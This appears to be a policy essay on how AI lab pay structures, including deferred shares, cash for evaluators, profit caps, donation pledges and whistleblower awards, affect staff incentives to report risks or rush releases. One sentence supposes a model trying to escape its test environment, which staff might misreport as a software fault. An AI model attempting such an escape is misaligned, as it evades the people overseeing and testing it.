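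Debt-like pay makes risky releases less attractive to executives. In the earlier example of a release that adds 2% to a lab's value, an executive with $20 million in shares gains on average as long as the chance of ruin is below about 2%. If she instead has $10 million in shares and $10 million in debt-like pay, a successful release earns her only $200,000, but ruin still costs her all $20 million. She then gains on average only if the chance of ruin is below about 1%.

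Sundaram and Yermack's *Pay Me Later* (2007) examined the pensions of chief executives at 237 large American companies. Executives with large pensions relative to their shares ran their companies more conservatively. The pensions may not have caused this, since cautious people may prefer a company that offers a good pension, and pensions grow as executives get older.

As governor of the Bank of England, Mark Carney supported a version that would not require bankruptcy. E-reward's *Bonus cap driving up fixed pay, says Bank of England* describes his "performance bonds", funds that a bank would build up from senior executives' pay and could use to cover large fines or rebuild its capital. If a lab used such a fund to pay regulatory fines, its executives would lose money over much smaller failures.

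Without a trigger of that kind, debt-like pay would do little to encourage caution at a company worth $1.5 trillion, because the company could survive an accident that killed many people. It could even discourage caution at a smaller lab that was losing money. If a six-month pause might bankrupt the lab, executives with large unsecured pensions would have a strong reason to oppose the pause.

### Transocean's safety bonuses for 2010

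Some companies tie pay directly to safety. Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that exploded in April 2010, killing 11 people and causing an enormous oil spill. In its report on executive pay for that year, the company said 2010 was its best year for safety by its own statistics. Barr (2011) called this "the corporate public relations blunder of the year" in *Bonuses come first at Transocean*.

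Transocean (2011) explained the calculation in a letter to the American securities regulator. Safety made up a quarter of the executives' target bonus. Half of that depended on the rate of injuries and illnesses, which was 0.74 per 200,000 hours of work against a target of 0.73. The other half depended on how serious each incident could have been, and the company beat its target on this measure. The formula gave executives 115% of the target payment for safety.

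A fatal accident scored 30 points on the severity scale, the same as ten injuries that needed medical treatment. The published scale had no higher score for an accident that killed several people or destroyed a rig. A low injury rate means that workers seldom fall or drop things, but it is a poor guide to the risk of a well exploding. In 2007, after an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, a panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, criticised the company for similarly relying on injury rates to judge the risk of major accidents.

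Transocean's directors could override the formula. Because of the deaths, they cancelled the half based on the injury rate but left the other half, so executives received 67.4% of the target payment for safety. A year earlier, they had cancelled the executives' entire bonus after fatal accidents in four regions within a short time.

The amounts were also too small to matter much. The chief executive's safety payment was roughly $150,000 on a salary of $900,000. His share awards that year, none of which depended on the safety record, had a target value of $5.4 million.

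Bonuses based on injury counts can also make people hide injuries. At Transocean, the managers responsible for a rig first scored the severity of its incidents themselves, although the company reviewed their scores. *Under-reporting of Work-Related Disorders in the Workplace* (Pransky et al., 1999) surveyed industrial workers with similar jobs. Fewer than 5% had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year, though more than 85% had symptoms and 30% had lost time or needed lighter duties. Workers' reasons for not reporting included fear of reprisals, and the researchers concluded that safety incentives had indirectly discouraged reporting.

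*Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, found only two studies that tested whether safety incentive programmes affected injury reporting, and neither found a link. Experts interviewed for the review still thought that rewards for low injury rates could discourage reports. The danger is probably greater at an AI lab, because some incidents there are easier to hide than a broken leg. An engineer could, for example, describe a model's attempt to escape its test environment as a software fault. If a lab paid bonuses for low incident counts, its testers would also have a financial reason to avoid finding problems.

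### Microsoft's pay for security

In June 2024, after hackers had broken into Microsoft's systems several times, its president, Brad Smith, told a committee of Congress that executives' bonuses would depend partly on security. According to ITPro's *Microsoft was slammed for its lax cyber security practices*, each executive's bonus would reflect their department's security performance, and an independent cyber board would review it before payment.

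A reviewer can ask whether a department fixed its known weaknesses, even if nobody attacked it that year, and can give credit to a manager who found and reported a breach. Managers therefore gain less by hiding incidents than they would under Transocean's formula. But outsiders can't easily check a reviewer's judgement, and reviewers may be reluctant to mark down a powerful executive.

The money at stake is again a small part of total pay. In 2024 Satya Nadella, the chief executive, asked for a smaller cash bonus because of the security failures and received about $5.2 million, roughly half what he would otherwise have received. His total pay still rose by 63% to $79.1 million, mostly in shares. In October 2026 his pay fell slightly, to $90.6 million, but Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’*, linked the fall to weaker Xbox revenue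 rather than to security.

### A contract for a lab executive

American stock exchanges require listed companies to recover some executive pay when they have to correct their accounts. The rule covers Alphabet, Meta and, since its listing, Anthropic. But it applies to false accounts, not unsafe models, and it exempts shares that vest only because someone stayed in the job. It is unclear whether any frontier lab in 2026 cancels or recovers pay over a safety failure, since a lab could put such a term in executives' contracts without announcing it.

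Under one possible deferred-pay plan, an executive receives $10 million of shares a year, and the lab holds back $4 million of them for five years. An outside panel can cancel all the held-back shares if it finds that the lab seriously broke its published safety framework. After five years, at a steady share price, she has $20 million at risk. Suppose she also has $50 million of shares she is free to sell.

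She is now considering a release before the required tests are finished. It would raise the share price by 2%, adding $1.4 million to the value of her $70 million of shares. If the panel discovers the breach, she loses the held-back shares, by then worth $20.4 million. On average, she would lose money from the release if the chance of discovery is above about 7%. If the panel could cancel only the $4 million from the year of the breach, the threshold would be 34%. British regulators also let banks cut deferred awards from years other than the year of the failure.

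The choice of panel matters because every executive would try to influence it. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could appoint the panel, since Anthropic gives the trustees no share in its profits. OpenAI's foundation is less suitable because it owns a large stake in OpenAI. Google and Meta would have to find a body outside the company and pay it the same fee whatever it found.

Executives could try to escape the penalty by having the lab weaken its framework. To prevent this, the contract could apply the framework in force when they received the shares, unless the panel approves a change. That would delay sensible revisions too, but a short delay seems acceptable. The contract would also have to forbid executives to insure themselves against the loss. Banks raised salaries to make up for the bonus cap, and directors would have to resist doing the same for this penalty.

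Under-reporting is a more serious problem, because a panel cannot punish a breach it never hears about. The contract could cancel only a tenth of an executive's shares if she reports the breach herself within 30 days. After a breach, reporting it costs her about $2 million, while hiding it risks $20 million, so she does better to report it if the chance of discovery is above 10%. A planned breach would still lose her money, because the $2 million is more than the $1.4 million she gains from the release. If the panel has little access to the lab, however, the chance of discovery may be well below 10%, and the contract then gives her a reason to keep test results from the panel.

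Several people usually share responsibility for a release. The chief executive may blame the head of testing, who may reply that she had only two weeks for testing. To avoid years of argument, the panel could decide only whether the lab broke its framework and, if it did, cancel the shares of everyone who approved the release. Executives who had objected in writing beforehand would keep theirs. Some would object to everything as a precaution, but even routine objections would leave a record that directors could read before the release.

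A five-year period would have covered most of the bad outcomes that British banks discovered. Five years may be too short for AI, since a thief could keep a stolen model for longer than that before using it. The contract avoids part of this problem because its penalties depend on breaches, so the panel can act on skipped tests within months, even if nobody has been hurt.

The contract is a much weaker deterrent against a disaster that destroys the lab. The shares would already be worthless, so cancelling them would add no penalty, and $20 million is trivial compared with damage in the billions or trillions. The contract also doesn't deter a release that is dangerous but complies with the framework. It can discourage executives from breaking promises the lab has already made, so its value depends on how good those promises are.

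Deferral could also make it harder for people to leave in protest. If an executive forfeited the held-back shares by resigning, leaving would cost her another $20 million. She should therefore keep the shares when she leaves and receive them on the original dates, unless the panel finds a serious breach in a release she approved. The lab itself should not be able to cancel them, or it could use them to keep her quiet, as OpenAI once did with vested equity.

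If managers could freeze shares, even only during an investigation, they could do it to a colleague who had complained about a release and keep the freeze in place until she gave up. Only the panel should be able to order a freeze, with a time limit of perhaps six months. The scheme should also exclude ordinary researchers, because they rarely decide on releases and the panel would depend on their willingness to speak.

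## Cash pay, donated shares and protected resignation

Deferring more of an ordinary researcher's pay would only add to what she could lose by quitting. A lab could instead make her wealth depend less on its share price, or reduce what she would lose by resigning on principle. Labs have tried only a few ways of doing this, and nobody has measured the effect on safety. The case for them rests mostly on arithmetic and on practice in other industries.

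### Cash for the people who judge risk

In *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, a post from September 2024, Adam Scholl pointed out that AI companies paid nearly all their staff substantially in equity, including the people who decide whether a new model is safe to release. Those people could lose a huge sum by reporting a danger. Scholl proposed paying them in cash instead.

American regulations already impose a similar rule on auditors, who may not audit a company whose shares they own. Anthropic applies the principle to the trustees who elect most of its directors, but not to the staff who test its models. In the earlier example, a head of testing with $44 million in shares gains $880,000 if the release goes ahead, whereas she would gain nothing if the lab had always paid her in cash.

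One commenter on the post put mid-level pay at the large labs at $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. Paying a thousand such people entirely in cash would cost roughly another $600 million a year. Another commenter replied that only a small fraction of staff work on evaluations. Equity grants have become more valuable since then, but the cost still looks manageable. If a lab replaced $5 million of equity a year for each of 30 evaluators, it would spend $150 million a year. By comparison, Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to Sataua (2026) in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*.

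Jeff Kaufman suggests in *Startup Equity* that companies sell the stock they would have granted and pay all their staff market rates in cash. Employees already depend on the company for their jobs, so its shares should be worth less to them than to an outside investor.

Some recruits who expect the share price to multiply would turn down a cash job. That is a drawback for most posts, but it may be an advantage for an evaluator's post, because the people it deters are the ones most optimistic about the company. The lab still has to replace the equity in full. If evaluators received only the salary, good researchers would have a strong reason to work on making models more capable instead. Fore found Anthropic advertising base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for senior software engineers, which is a small part of what colleagues with shares may earn.

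A commenter who supported cash pay also raised the best objection to it. People take a warning more seriously when it costs the person giving it a lot of money, and colleagues may trust an evaluator more if she has the same stake as they do. Another commenter replied that a well-run company would act on the risk estimate itself, under rules set in advance, however loyal the evaluator seemed. The first agreed, but did not expect labs to be that well run. Even in a badly run lab, though, shares make warnings rarer as well as more convincing. If ten evaluators see an alarming result and their shares keep seven of them quiet, managers hear three warnings instead of ten, although each one is more convincing.

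The lab would also have to decide who counts as an evaluator. Scholl meant the people responsible for judging risk, while one commenter would have felt safer if no technical or policy staff held equity. A narrow definition costs less but makes it harder to change jobs within the lab, since a researcher who moves into testing has to give up future share grants. If she can move back a year later and get shares again, she still has a reason to please the managers who will approve the move.

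Staff who switch to cash pay also keep the shares they already own. An evaluator who joined Anthropic in 2023 may own tens of millions of dollars' worth, and she would have to sell them before the switch did much to reduce her financial interest in the company. American officials who must sell shares to avoid a conflict of interest can postpone the capital gains tax, but lab staff cannot. Cash pay doesn't protect an evaluator from a manager who threatens to dismiss her either, but a contract that guaranteed her salary for two years after a dismissal would help.

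### Early sales and a stake in several labs

Staff who already hold shares can sell some and invest the money elsewhere, such as in a fund that tracks the whole stock market. OpenAI's tender offers and the early sales at Anthropic's listing made this possible for many people.

Letting staff sell shares early does little harm to a lab's recruitment, since people like being able to turn shares into cash. It also protects staff from losses like those Cerebras employees suffered when they kept their shares. However, someone about to sell may want a release just before the sale. Small sales at regular intervals would reduce that temptation. The preset trading plans that Anthropic considered could work this way if each plan sold, say, 3% of a person's vested shares every month. Dong reports a lawyer's view that more companies, particularly start-ups with a lot of confidential research, are considering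 preset plans for ordinary staff.

Employees of several labs could also pool their shares in a fund. Suppose a researcher has $10 million in her own lab, and a rushed release would raise its value by 2% and lower the value of each of three rivals by 1%. She would gain $200,000. If she instead held $4 million in her own lab and $2 million in each rival, she would gain $80,000 on the first and lose $60,000 on the others, for a net gain of only $20,000. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the formal model of an AI race described earlier, teams also take fewer risks when they care less about a rival winning.

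No frontier lab is known to offer such a fund. The nearest evidence comes from airlines. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu's *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018) found that American air fares were 3% to 7% higher because the same large investors owned shares in competing airlines. Other economists dispute the result, and those investors had more influence over managers than most employees do. The finding suggests that owners of several competitors may prefer less competition, which is good for safety in a race but usually bad for customers. Competition authorities might therefore object to a fund that the labs organised together.

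The fund does not reduce a researcher's financial interest in the industry as a whole. If governments imposed a slowdown that cut every lab's value by 10%, she would lose $1 million with or without the fund. A fund that tracks the whole market would reduce her loss, but she would still lose something because chip makers and cloud companies make up a large part of the market.

### OpenAI's profit cap

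When OpenAI set up a for-profit company in 2019, it capped its investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and any profit beyond the caps belonged to the non-profit. OpenAI also capped the profit participation units it gave its staff.

A cap on how far shares can rise matters most for large gambles. Suppose a lab has a plan with a 10% chance of multiplying its value by 50 and a 90% chance of ruin. On average the plan multiplies the value by five, so a shareholder who cares only about the average should want it. If her shares can rise to no more than five times their present value, the plan leaves her with half of what she has now on average, and she should oppose it. A cap does little to discourage rushing ordinary releases, because a release that adds 2% to the lab's value is worth the same to her with or without the cap, unless her shares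 have nearly reached it.

In May 2025 Sam Altman told staff that the capped structure had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate advanced AI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. When OpenAI restructured that October, it removed the caps and gave staff and investors ordinary stock. The non-profit exchanged its claim on everything above the caps for 26% of the company, plus a right to more shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years.

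Altman's argument is also the best objection to caps, because a lab that limits its shares has to compete for researchers and investors with labs that do not. A high cap, such as $50 million per person, should deter few recruits, but investors who provide billions may care more about the limit. OpenAI also dropped its caps just as its rising valuation was making them more likely to limit returns. A lab that wanted its cap to last would need to require an independent body's consent to change it, and even that may not be enough. OpenAI had a non-profit board and negotiated its restructuring with two state attorneys general, but it still dropped the caps.

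A commenter on Scholl's post suggested "windfall equity", which would pay out only if AI safely brought enormous benefits to the world. Such shares would not reward an early release for its own sake. But someone would have to decide whether the condition had been met, perhaps decades later, and most recruits would want money sooner.

### Shares promised to charity

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*, reports that Dario Amodei presented the pledge in January as a response to the concentration of wealth, rather than as a safeguard against unsafe releases. Anthropic repeated the pledge in its October filing, where it applies to the founders' personal equity in Anthropic. The Associated Press valued the pledge at $112 billion at the offering price.

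The founders can withdraw their pledges to donate shares. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with no fixed timing, amounts or recipients. Donating the shares also need not reduce the founders' power. Sataua calculates that a founder could give away 98% of his shares and still help decide how to vote the founders' controlling share.

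A person who gives away 80% of a $44 million stake keeps $8.8 million. If a release adds 2% to the share price, she privately gains $176,000 instead of $880,000. But her causes gain the other $704,000, and she presumably chose them because she cares about them. Let S be the value of her stake and f the fraction she has pledged. Let w be the value to her of a dollar for her causes, compared with a dollar of her own, and m the number of shares the company adds for each one she gives. Her interest in the share price is then the same as if she owned, for herself alone, shares worth

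S × (1 − f + w × f × (1 + m))

Without a match, m is zero. A donor then behaves as if she owned $8.8 million if she does not care about her causes at all (w = 0), and the full $44 million if she values them as much as her own spending (w = 1). The pledge therefore weakens the tie most for the least committed donors, who are also the most likely to abandon the pledge.

Company matching strengthens the tie. In 2022, Anthropic advertised a match of three shares for every one an employee donated, on up to half of the employee's grant. For people who joined from about 2025, the match was reportedly one for one, on up to a quarter. Early employees kept the better terms. According to Canelakes, the plan documents that Anthropic filed with its registration statement confirm both ratios, and about half the staff take part. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion of stock,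 which would bring $53 billion in matching shares at a share price of $95.

| Terms on a $10 million grant | Employee's largest matched gift | Company adds | Causes receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early staff | $5 million | $15 million | $20 million |
| Later staff | $2.5 million | $2.5 million | $5 million |

Under the early terms, an employee who gives half her shares to charity and values a dollar for her causes as much as a dollar for herself has two and a half times as much reason to want a higher share price as she would without the programme. If a dollar for charity is worth only 25 cents to her, her interest in the price is as strong as if she had pledged nothing. Under the later terms, this break-even value is 50 cents. The less generous later terms saved shareholders money and probably made the offer less attractive to recruits who wanted to give, but they also reduced the extra incentive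 to favour speed.

A match can also make resigning harder. Suppose $6 million of an early employee's units have not vested, she has pledged half of them, and Anthropic matches only shares that vest. If she leaves, she loses $3 million for herself and her causes lose $12 million. Someone who took the job partly to give money away may find the second loss harder to accept.

Donors may also have reason to accept more risk. The shareholder in the earlier example would accept at most a 0.5% chance of ruin for a 2% gain, because nearly all her wealth was in Anthropic. If she planned to give the money to malaria prevention, where her gift would be a small part of total funding, she might accept a chance close to 2%. But many colleagues may support the same charities with the same shares, and a collapse would wipe out all their gifts at once.

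Anthropic has contributed 5% of its shares to its Public Benefit Fund, which gives the causes a further interest in the company's growth. The board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises 50% above a set baseline. Canelakes cites a report that the baseline is the offering price, which would put the next threshold at about $124.50 a share. The company would then be worth about $2.25 trillion, and the extra 2% about $45 billion.

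The best remedy is for donors to give the shares irrevocably and for the charity to sell them at once, so that neither the donor nor the cause gains from a later rise in price. But the lock-up covers gifts as well as sales, and many employees cannot give away most of their shares until spring 2027 (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Charities that keep their shares may not be able to vote them independently. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found two irrevocable agreements among Anthropic's filed contracts that let the chief executive vote charities' shares.

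Matching donations takes little cash because the company pays in stock, but other shareholders bear the cost. Weinberg, in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, calls the expense a surprising glimpse of the wealth about to reach non-profits.

### Safety groups that depend on a lab's success

Some of this money will probably go to organisations that study or criticise AI labs. If an evaluator gets $6 million of its $10 million budget from Anthropic shareholders and the shares fall by half, it may have to find another $3 million or lay people off. Its staff would also know that a damaging report on Anthropic could hurt their own donors.

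Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* shows that safety groups had prepared unevenly for gifts from lab employees by March 2026. METR told Transformer that it accepts no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and that it had turned down other donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, does take money from large labs. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had published no conflict-of-interest policy on gifts from lab employees.

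Anthropic's scaling policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the February rewrite of the policy, acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for potential reviewers. A reviewing organisation could therefore depend on donations from Anthropic shareholders even if it owns no shares itself.

Dependence can also influence which organisations grow. Critics expect donors from the industry to prefer groups that make labs safer without slowing them down. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. That is her interpretation of a funding decision. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder. Donors could favour some groups without intending to, because many lab employees and safety researchers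 already share a view of AI, and large gifts would make that view more prominent.

But safety research needs money, and refusing gifts from the people most worried about AI could leave it much smaller. The two concerns are easier to reconcile if the rules depend on an organisation's work. A group that judges whether a lab's model is safe should refuse money from the lab and its staff, as METR largely does. A group that develops better tests for everyone to use has less reason to refuse, especially if it sells donated shares immediately and keeps a few years' budget in reserve.

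### Keeping some equity after a safety breach

Researchers who have not given up their shares may still want to resign over a broken promise. American executives' contracts often let them leave for "good reason", such as a pay cut or a forced move, and still collect severance pay or receive some shares early. The executive usually has to complain in writing and give the company about 30 days to fix the problem. A lab could count a serious, documented breach of its own safety framework as a good reason, and extend the clause to researchers. Rijo lists a severance plan among the contracts Anthropic filed, so the company already has a document that could include such a term.

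In the earlier example, a researcher who leaves after 18 months forfeits $7.5 million. If her shares continued to vest for another year, she would receive $3 million of that and forfeit $4.5 million. With no better offer elsewhere, she would resign if leaving was worth more than $4.5 million to her, rather than $7.5 million. More people could then credibly threaten to leave. A lab could avoid paying simply by running the missing test within the 30 days.

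Accelerated vesting would give her the $3 million of shares at once. If she wants to speak publicly, that is better than continued vesting, which would leave her waiting a year for shares from a company she may be criticising. Paying her in cash, at the share price on the day of her report, would be better still, because her warning could not reduce the amount.

Some people might invent a breach before leaving for a rival. If a panel accepted one false claim in twenty, a false claim would be worth $150,000 on average to someone who had already decided to leave. The panel could require a written report dated before the claimant accepted another job, and could take the money back if she had knowingly lied. It should not punish honest mistakes, or few people would report ambiguous results.

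The lab cannot be the one to certify that it committed a breach, so an outside panel would have to decide, like the one suggested for executives' deferred shares. The panel should examine the evidence while the researcher still works at the lab, because she cannot safely take confidential test results with her. It would also need direct access to the lab's records, since managers could otherwise defeat a true claim by withholding the result that proved it.

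A more serious objection is that the scheme pays the most careful people to leave. If 20 of them left after a breach, the lab would have 20 fewer critics the next time. The panel's finding could therefore give a researcher two years in which to leave on these terms, with protection from dismissal throughout. She could stay, argue for repairs and leave later if nothing changed, and managers would have more reason to listen to her.

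The clause should deter few recruits and might attract careful researchers. But it covers only broken promises. Jacob Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, so a clause of this kind would have given him nothing. A broader right to leave over any sincere concern would have helped him, but it would be nearly impossible to police.

Longer deadlines for buying shares would help everyone who holds options, and no panel would have to judge why someone left. In *beyond one size fits all for startup employee options*, an interview published by the investment firm a16z, Ben Horowitz credits Adam D'Angelo, later an OpenAI director, with replacing the usual 90 days with a ten-year period. It seems fair to let departing colleagues keep pay they have earned, even though the staff who remain would benefit less from expired options.

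### Support funds, lawyers and awards

A fund outside the labs could pay researchers' living costs after they resign. With $20 million, it could give 40 people $500,000 each. That could matter a great deal to a junior researcher with $30,000 in the bank and a visa that depends on her job, but it would hardly matter to someone who forfeited $7.5 million and had already sold shares worth more than that.

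The fund could ask for evidence of a sincere concern without having to prove that the lab broke a rule. It could also limit its grants to people who were not joining another lab, which would remove most of the reward for a false claim. Because the fund might drain labs of careful staff, it could top up salaries at evaluators and government institutes, where people who left would continue to use what they knew. Its donors should not include the labs, or many people whose wealth still depends on them.

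Legal help supports people who stay at a lab as well as those who resign. The law professor Lawrence Lessig represented the group behind "A Right to Warn" for free in 2024, and the American non-profit Whistleblower Aid offers free legal help to people reporting wrongdoing. A permanent defence fund would make such help more dependable. Its lawyers could turn away weak or dishonest cases and tell a researcher what she may safely disclose before she discloses it. The main danger is that a lab with billions of dollars can afford to continue a lawsuit long after the fund runs out.

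Of the designs here, only whistleblower awards could make someone richer for speaking up. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in American health care, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care employees could often claim a share of the money recovered for the government. Health care differs in other ways, but the gap is large enough to suggest that money matters.

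California's SB 53 has no such awards. Its fines are capped at $1 million per violation, so even a 30% award would be at most $300,000 per violation, far less than a well-paid researcher could lose. A useful award would need much larger fines or a separate pool of money. It should also require proof of a breach rather than proof of harm, because the best warnings come early enough to prevent harm. One commenter on Scholl's post suggested paying evaluators nothing until they were proved right, then giving them a huge prize. Another replied that this would exclude people without other income and leave evaluators short of money and easy to influence. Paying an award on top of a normal salary avoids that problem.

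Awards could tempt staff to exaggerate, or to take a problem to regulators before their managers can fix it. Regulators pay only after proving a case, which discourages made-up claims. If someone reports internally first and contacts the SEC within 120 days, the SEC also treats her as having reported on the earlier date. A similar rule for AI would let a researcher try to stop a release from inside the lab without losing her claim to an award.

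The table gives the likely effect of each design on a researcher, compared with ordinary pay in vesting shares. These are judgements based on the arguments above rather than measured results.

| Design | Speaking up | Leaving on principle | Favouring speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash for evaluators | Easier, though colleagues may find the warning less striking | Cheaper, unless the lab defers the cash | Much less reason |
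| Regular early sales into a broad fund | Easier | More affordable, but she still loses unvested shares | Less reason |
| Fund holding several labs' shares | Easier about her own lab, not about the industry | Little change | Less reason to race, but the same reason to oppose an industry slowdown |
| Profit cap | Little change until she nears the cap | Little change until she nears the cap | Less reason to take huge gambles, not to avoid ordinary haste |
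| Donation pledge without a match | Somewhat easier if she cares little about the causes | Little change | Less reason, unless she values the causes as much as herself |
| Donation pledge with a match | Can be harder | Can be harder, because her causes lose too | Can be more reason |
| Protected resignation | Easier when she can document a breach | Cheaper after a panel confirms it | Little change |
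| Ten years to use options | Slightly easier | Cheaper for people without cash | Little change |
| Living-cost fund | Easier for junior staff | Cheaper for people with few savings | No change |
| Legal-defence fund | Easier | Slightly easier | No change |
| Whistleblower award | Much easier if the award is large | No need to leave | Partly offset by the chance of an award |
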